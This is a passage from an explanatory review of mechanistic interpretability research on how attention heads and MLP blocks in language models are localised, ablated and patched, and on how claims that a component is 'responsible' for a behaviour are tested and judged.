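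The subcomponent that directs attention to recent tokens is active on 96.7% of tokens. It also pairs with a key subcomponent for punctuation and line breaks, and together they direct several heads to the last boundary in the text. Removing the recent-token subcomponent would therefore disrupt both behaviours. A pair of subcomponents is a more specific unit than either member, but there are many more pairs to test.

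### Why researchers still use heads

Heads have an advantage over all these alternatives because the model itself computes each head's output as a separate term, which a researcher can remove exactly. Features and subcomponents come from an additional round of training, and they leave part of the model's computation unexplained. When Kamath and colleagues tried to find out how the model had worked out that 1945 was correct, the unexplained part of the signal hid the earlier steps. The meaning of an exact ablation can still be unclear, as the example with two heads showed, but the measured effect doesn't depend on how well someone trained another network.

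Some heads also keep a recognisable role under quite different methods. Besides induction heads, identified by score, Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for heads that attend from the point of prediction to the answer. In their largest model, all 25 such heads belonged to the core shared by circuits for common and rare words. This result covers only a literal copying task, so the heads may do other things elsewhere. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced pages where readers can inspect more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Its example is a head in Qwen3.5-0.8B that attends to earlier copies of a beetle's Latin name to continue it.

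A head's role in one model may not carry over to another, even if the two models differ only in their random starting weights. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* compared heads across independent training runs and found that those in the middle layers were the least consistent, while the residual stream was comparatively stable. The answer-selection and same-set heads are both in middle layers, so a list of such heads is best read as a description of one trained model.

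### What Anthropic tried instead

For MLP blocks, researchers can train a transcoder, a substitute network whose units are easier to interpret than the original neurons. In *Progress on Attention* (April 2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues described Anthropic's attempts to do something similar for attention. They first trained a layer with many more heads to imitate an existing attention layer, with a penalty that favoured simple heads. Some of the new heads did induction or linked specific words, but the results were messy and problems with the training remained unsolved.

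Jermyn and colleagues had more success with multitoken transcoders, in which each feature moves information between positions using its own fixed mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. They trained versions with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. They took this as moderate evidence that the natural units are spread across heads. Features that can mix several patterns should fit better in any case, so the loss of interpretability is perhaps the stronger evidence. The induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, although they could have used any mixture.

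The units may also extend across layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained networks to find features in what the heads of layers 4 and 10 copy. A single network trained on both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate networks, one for each layer, to reach the same accuracy.

None of this explained why a head attends where it does. Multitoken transcoders take the original attention patterns as given, and features trained on an attention layer's output describe only that output. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild the patterns from matched pairs of simple query and key features, but could not do so accurately with a reasonably small number of features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of what the reconstruction captured, and adding more barely improved it. Three months later, Kamath and colleagues published a method that made progress on this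 question by keeping the heads and explaining their attention scores one prompt at a time.

Other researchers also start from individual heads. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) splits a head's attention into simpler directions. In Pythia heads used in the John-and-Mary task, a few directions generally accounted for more of the attention at the end of training than at the start. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further to make its attention sparse. In one example after this training, a small set of heads carried the idea of "large" to a later position and turned it into "small".

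A year after Anthropic's progress report, Luger and colleagues wrote that the field still had no equivalent of transcoders for attention. Existing substitutes let each feature write in only one direction, so they split a behaviour such as copying, which can move almost any token, into many features. Bushnaq and colleagues are more optimistic about their own method, but they have shown it only on their small model. Luger and colleagues suggest starting with a single case by replacing the line-width head with three heads, one each for line breaks, years and split words, and checking whether their outputs add up to the original head's output.

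## What the cases share and how to judge a localisation claim

The table compares seven localisation claims. The last two date from 2026, so other researchers have had little time to test them.

| Claim | Components searched | Intervention | Control | Left untested | Later findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads account for most in-context learning | Heads, in models of up to six layers | Zero one head at a time | The same test on every other head | MLP blocks, larger models | In larger models, few-shot learning depends more on function-vector heads |
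| Retrieval heads find facts in long documents | Heads | Mask the top heads together | Random heads, apparently from any layer | MLP blocks | Other scores give partly different lists, and removing some of those does more damage |
| Only softmax attention retrieves in hybrid models | Softmax attention | Switch off all or part of it | Scores on other benchmarks | State-space layers, MLP blocks | In other hybrids, linear attention helps determine what softmax attention looks up |
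| 26 heads complete the John-and-Mary sentences | Heads, with MLP blocks only in an appendix | Path patching, then mean ablation of all other heads | A smaller circuit and sampled subsets | What the MLP blocks do | Larger models also compensate for lost heads, partly through MLP blocks |
| Middle MLP blocks recall facts | MLP blocks and attention | Restore ten layers at a time | The same test on attention | Individual heads | Tracing doesn't predict where edits work, and early attention matters more in some models |
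| Late MLP layers produce wrong signs | MLP layers and 5 to 12 heads per model | Remove one component, then five layers | 40 random sets of MLP layers | Most heads | – |
| Examples of the same task share a circuit | Every head and MLP block | Zero the circuit | Random sets, often with too few MLP blocks | Most combinations | – |

Later researchers usually corrected the idea that little else mattered, or that the same components mattered for every version of the task. They seldom found that the named components had no effect. Testing components together also changed the conclusions in several cases. For example, 11 of GPT-2 Small's MLP blocks looked unimportant when tested one at a time, but removing them together reversed which name the model rated as more likely.

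The cases differ in what the original search missed. For few-shot learning, it missed other heads, which nobody had a score for at the time. In hybrid models it missed another kind of layer, and in the John-and-Mary task it missed, in part, the MLP blocks. Adding MLP blocks to every search would have helped in some cases but not with few-shot learning. Even scoring every head and block isn't always enough. Li and Subramani did this, but in three of their five models the resulting circuits were barely specific to their tasks.

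### Four meanings of "responsible"

A researcher who calls a component responsible for a behaviour may mean that the component contributes to the behaviour, is necessary for it, is sufficient for it, or is the only component that produces it. Each of these claims requires different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The component takes part | Changing its output changes the behaviour, or its contribution to the answer, more than a control does | The name movers in GPT-2 Small, even though removing all three cost only 5% |
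| It is necessary | Removing it damages the behaviour more than removing a matched control | Softmax attention in the hybrids that Michalak tested |
| It is sufficient | Restoring it, or keeping only it, reproduces the behaviour, with a statement of what else was running | 40 retrieval heads that made Llama 3.1 8B copy poem titles, with the rest of the model intact |
| It is the only one | A full sweep, including groups, finds no other component that matters | None of the seven cases |

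More than one component can pass the tests for both necessity and sufficiency. In the earlier example, head A and MLP block B must both work. A researcher who tested only A would call it necessary and sufficient, but B would pass the same tests.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe this problem in terms of causal inference. They distinguish three kinds of question: whether two things occur together, whether changing one changes the other, and what would have happened on a particular input if something had been different. Researchers who find a circuit often claim that it is a key part of the mechanism. According to Joshi and colleagues, ablation shows only that removing the circuit changes the model's behaviour on the tested prompts, which is "not yet a unique localisation". They call a set of explanations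 that fit the same results an equivalence class. In the example, "A does it alone" and "A and B do it together" belong to the same class until someone ablates B.

Joshi and colleagues consider questions about particular inputs especially hard to answer. Such questions seem easier to answer with ablation than in medicine, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with a head removed, while a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. The rerun shows what the model would have written without that head, but it doesn't rule out rival explanations of the result.

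Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list three assumptions that researchers make when they infer a mechanism from activation patching:

- The components they patch include every causal route to the behaviour.
- The patch doesn't open a route that the model normally leaves unused.
- The measure reflects the behaviour they want to explain.

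Each assumption has failed somewhere in research on attention heads. The MLP blocks in GPT-2 Small violate the first, and a study of patches along single directions, described below, concerns the second. The third failed when other researchers used a gap in loss between early and late tokens to measure few-shot learning. Lin and Liu want authors to state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would follow if it failed.

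Lin and Liu support this proposal with an audit of ten interpretability papers, none of which had a section on such assumptions. They picked the papers deliberately and one person coded them, so the audit can't show how common the problem is. In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and publication details. None appeared to have such a section, but this means little because the coders didn't read the main text. Lin and Liu also object that "Interpretability in the Wild" never stated the assumption that its circuit included all causal routes. But the paper tested the circuit for completeness and reported large failures, which is arguably more useful than stating the assumption.

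### Moving a head's output to another prompt

A head can be necessary for a task and carry information about it without carrying the instruction that determines what the model does. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this in three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. He zeroed heads and ranked them by how much more this damaged one kind of task than any other:

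$$\text{selectivity}_h = \Delta_{\text{target}}(h) - \max_{\text{other}} \Delta_{\text{other}}(h)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the drop in the right answer's log-probability. If removing a head gives a drop of 1.5 on clock times, 0.4 on dates and 0.1 on everything else, the head's selectivity is 1.1.

Quirke then checked whether a simple classifier could identify the task from the selected heads' outputs, and whether restoring those outputs on the same prompt repaired the damage. Finally, he copied a head's output from a prompt that asked for one operation into a prompt that asked for another. If the head carries an instruction such as "add", a model told to subtract should become more likely to add.

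The clock-time task in Qwen2.5 7B shows how the tests can disagree. Zeroing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, dividing its probability by about 6.5. The largest loss on any other kind of task was 0.486. Restoring the leading head's output while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing that head. But copying its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the addition answer's score by 1.209, while copying from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target raised the corresponding score by 1.338. The head seems to carry general information about the prompt. Without the second comparison, the rise of 1.209 would have looked like a successful transfer of addition.

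Quirke's main results include eight heads or groups of heads that passed the earlier tests and that act while the model reads the prompt. None transferred the operation cleanly, and for several the score hardly changed.

These failures are weaker evidence than the successes of the earlier tests. Quirke checked his method on a function vector. Inserting the vector into a prompt that left the task open raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80%, but it had no effect when the prompt explicitly instructed the model to do something else. A similar method overrode the instruction in a small model trained from scratch, but only in one of three training runs. So he has no example of the method overriding an explicit instruction in a large model, even where a suitable signal is known to exist.

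A head could also carry the operation jointly with other components, which would still carry the original instruction if only that head's output were replaced. Two of the six heads that failed individually were in the first layer, where heads read only the token vectors and are unlikely to hold a finished instruction. The transfer test is therefore best used only for claims that a particular head carries a particular operation, because a head can fail it and still take part in the task or be necessary for it. Quirke ran the full test on only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and task, and he tested no MLP blocks.

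### A patch that opens an unused route

Some researchers replace only part of a component's output, the part along one direction, because a direction may correspond more closely to a single idea than a whole head or block does. They often find the direction by optimisation, searching for one that changes the answer in the desired way. Such a search can succeed in a component that normally plays no part in the behaviour, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show with a network of three hidden units:

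$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

The network copies its input $x$ to its output $y$ through the third unit. The first unit also holds $x$, but the output does not depend on that unit. The second unit could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in values from a run with input 5. Patching the third unit changes the output to 5, as expected. Patching along the direction midway between the first two units also changes it to 5. The projection onto that direction differs between the runs because the first unit differs, but the patch shifts both units equally. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, so the patch produces the expected output through the second unit, which the network never uses.

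Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 Small on the John-and-Mary task. They searched the neurons of the layer 8 MLP, which sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, for a direction that encodes which name comes first. They then patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders.

| What they patched | Share of the logit difference removed | Answers changed to the repeated name |
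|---|---|---|
| All neurons in the MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that the block's output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole block slightly increased the preference for the right name, but patching a single direction within it removed almost half of that preference. Dropping the part of the direction that can't affect the block's output eliminated much of this effect. For a direction in the residual stream, the corresponding check reduced the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%, and further tests supported the view that the model uses that direction.

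Makelov and colleagues also show that a patch along one direction is roughly equivalent to an edit like ROME's. This could explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits can succeed in layers where causal tracing shows little effect. The edit may open a route that the model didn't use for the original fact.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They point out that even the third unit in the small network, which everyone agrees is the right one, fails the check, since patching only the part of its direction that the output reads gives 1.8 instead of 5. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak because the patch changed only 4.2% of the answers. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the logit difference matters more, because three components with effects of that size could together change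 the answer.

The reply shows that splitting a direction into used and ignored parts isn't a reliable test on its own, but it doesn't invalidate the comparison with the whole block. Replacing all the neurons' values with ones the model really produces didn't move the answer towards the other name, so the block probably doesn't carry this information in normal use. It could instead contain two signals that cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely. Most studies of attention heads replace a head's entire output, so this problem affects them less than it affects searches for directions.

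### Testing circuits against random ones

A circuit may look convincing because any selection of components of that size would do about as well. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned this worry into statistical tests. They started with three strict ones:

- Equivalence: the circuit should do better than the full model on about half the prompts and worse on the other half. They allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
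- Independence: after removal of the circuit, the remaining model's score on a prompt should have no statistical relation to the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path added to it.

They applied these tests to two circuits built into models by hand, which passed them all, and to four that researchers had discovered in trained models. The four were the circuits for induction, the John-and-Mary task, "greater-than", where the model completes a range of years with a later year, and "docstring", where it predicts the next variable name in a description of a Python function.

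| Test | Induction | John and Mary | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The two circuits that passed a test came from toy transformers. The circuits that failed all three tests came from GPT-2 Small, the only real language model in the group. The failure on independence is the most relevant to whether a circuit is the only mechanism. With the John-and-Mary circuit removed, the rest of GPT-2 Small still had information relevant to the task.

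On the first two tests, a pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because a circuit passes when the test doesn't detect a difference. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests would miss a real difference.

The circuits did much better in comparisons with random circuits. The two from GPT-2 Small reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. Removing any of the four did more damage than removing equally many connections from outside it, so they are clearly not arbitrary selections. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the John-and-Mary circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on how well each matched the model.

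One of their results casts doubt on ablation as a way to judge circuits. In GPT-2 Small, removing the whole model did less damage than removing the circuit alone when the replacement values came from altered prompts, but not when they were zeros. A large loss after removing a circuit can therefore depend on how the rest of the model reacts to mismatched input.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

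Researchers usually compare circuits by their faithfulness to the full model. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, created a benchmark that applies the same measure to different search methods. It covers the John-and-Mary task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours and school science questions. Their formula is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

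where $m$ is the logit difference between the right answer to the prompt and the right answer to an altered version of it, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. If the three logit differences are 3, 4 and 0, the faithfulness is 0.75.

A researcher can make a circuit look better by choosing a convenient size, so Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. They then calculate two scores from the resulting curve. The first is the area under the curve, which rewards components that help. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which penalises any departure from the full model. The difference matters for circuits like the one in GPT-2 Small, where two heads reduce the model's preference for the correct name. Leaving out such heads might give a circuit a faithfulness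 of 1.3 at some size, which improves the first score but counts as an error of 0.3 in the second.

Mueller and colleagues also keep some test data private. For the John-and-Mary task, the private sentences use names and objects that don't appear in the public data. The methods that did best at finding circuits were based on attribution, which includes estimates like those Li and Subramani used, or on optimising which connections to keep. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects also worked well. These comparisons can help a researcher choose a method, but a method that does well on the benchmark may still find a poor circuit for another task.

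The faithfulness score can mislead. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits for the same task. They scored faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's, then separately measured how well each circuit reproduced the model's answers on new prompts. In four tasks in pretrained models, with replacement values taken from other prompts, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score reproduced the answers less well in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method used to find the circuits. When the replacement values were zeros, the range was 37.6% to 44.1%.

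Many of these mistakes were small. When the signals around the circuit were replaced with values from other prompts, the preferred circuit in a misranked pair did worse by an average of only one to two percentage points. When they were replaced with zeros, the average loss reached 11.75 points for one search method. Both measures also run the circuit with replaced signals around it, but one compares all the output probabilities and the other only the chosen answer. The experiment shows that ranking circuits by faithfulness can favour one that reproduces fewer answers, but it does not show which of the two circuits is closer to the mechanism in the intact model.

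Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the replaced signals, which give the circuit's components unfamiliar inputs. They selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits and restored some of the full model's signals outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, at least one such restoration reversed the faithfulness ranking, on new prompts as well. But they tried up to 50 restorations per pair, and that many attempts might also have reversed some correct rankings. The stronger result is that restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough in 60 pairs, so a small part of what researchers treat as background can determine which circuit looks better.

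### Questions to ask of a study

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes shared guidelines for checking interpretability studies, including held-out data, tests on random baselines, and reports of negative cases. It also warns that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. The questions below are ordered by how much they limit a claim. For example, if a study never tested MLP blocks, no choice of control can show that they don't matter.

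1. What did the researchers search? A search of heads can support a claim about those heads, but not a claim that other components contribute nothing. The position in the text matters too, since a component may do its work long before the answer.

2. How did they choose the candidates, and did they test them on new data? The largest effect in a search is partly luck. The effect of Gemma's strongest head for wrong signs, for example, more than halved in new cases.

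3. Which replacement value did they use? Each kind has its own weaknesses, so a result that holds for several is more convincing. Lan and colleagues similarly recommend trying several kinds of altered prompts.

4. What was the control? Removing the same number of components of the same kind from the same layers is a good minimum. If the candidates also score highly for a rival mechanism, a further test should spare the components linked to that mechanism, as Yin and Steinhardt did with function-vector heads.

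5. Did they remove groups as well as single components? If so, comparing the joint loss with the sum of the single losses helps to tell additive effects from redundancy, provided the measure has no ceiling.

6. Did other tasks suffer? If they did, the components may do general work, though the comparison reveals little once performance on every task has collapsed.

7. Does another method agree? Agreement means more when the methods have different weaknesses. Two scores based on attention may agree because both ignore what a head writes. Disagreement also needs care, since Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with few connections in common could work equally well on the same task.

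Researchers may also disagree because they asked different questions. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. A third study later found both partly right, but the methods of the first two had made their results impossible to compare directly.

### Are retrieval heads "largely responsible"?

Wu, Wang and colleagues described retrieval heads as "largely responsible" for finding information in long texts. They searched only heads, so their evidence can't establish how much the MLP blocks contribute. Their new needles and questions about news articles were reasonable held-out tests, but answering them required only details stated in the text.

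The damage probably doesn't depend entirely on masking, because Gema and colleagues also found damage when they used another method to remove heads chosen by the original score. Wu, Wang and colleagues apparently didn't match their random heads by layer, but Wang, Li and colleagues used matched controls, which make a layer effect less likely.

Wu, Wang and colleagues removed heads in groups rather than one at a time. Written-out reasoning also got worse, but this may still be because the model failed to retrieve details from the question that the reasoning depends on. Gema and colleagues' tests on remembered facts and arithmetic provide some evidence that heads of this general kind have a specific role.

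Other methods also find that a small share of heads matters for retrieval, but they identify different sets of heads. Removing heads chosen by their attention from the question does more damage than removing those on the original list, which is evidence that the original list leaves out some of the heads involved.

"Largely responsible" also suggests a share of the computation, which ablation doesn't measure. In the extended Llama 2 7B, the 31-point gap between masking the top 20 heads and masking 20 random ones doesn't mean that the top heads do about a third of the retrieval. If they supply one necessary step, removing more of them could destroy the whole ability even if other components do most of the computation.

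The original evidence supports, at most, the claim that in the models tested, the heads that most often copy from the needle are jointly necessary for good performance on needle tests, and that removing them does much more damage than removing the same number of random heads. Later work also supports the claim that these heads belong to a larger group, and that which members matter most depends on the model, the task and the stage of answering. Kahardipraja and colleagues also showed that directing a related set of heads to a piece of text is enough to make a model copy it, as long as the rest of the model is running.

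To support the original wording, "largely responsible", researchers would have to score heads and MLP blocks with the same measure at the positions of the needle, the question and the answer. They would then have to keep the selected heads intact, replace the information about the needle in everything else, and check how much of the retrieval ability remains. The wording would be fair if most of it remained and if removing the heads destroyed retrieval but not other abilities.

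### When testing a single component is enough

Testing one head can be enough to show that it can affect a behaviour. If changing the head's output reliably changes the answer and suitable controls don't, that conclusion holds whatever the other components do. Such a result can also refute a claim that only other components matter. But if removing a head changes nothing, that doesn't show the head plays no part, because it may have a backup, as the strongest induction head did in Singh and colleagues' small model.

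In a model without MLP blocks, a researcher who has tested every head and the relevant groups of heads has no other blocks to test. A claim about only the head itself may not require testing every component. Luger and colleagues could examine which features make a head attend to a foreign city without knowing what else in the model detects the mismatch. To claim that the model relies on this head to spot the wrong city, they would have needed ablations and a search for alternatives.

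If a researcher only wants to change a behaviour, it doesn't matter whether the chosen component normally produces it. An edit to one MLP block can be useful if it works on new prompts and leaves other answers unchanged. Checking this requires tests on many prompts, but not on many components.
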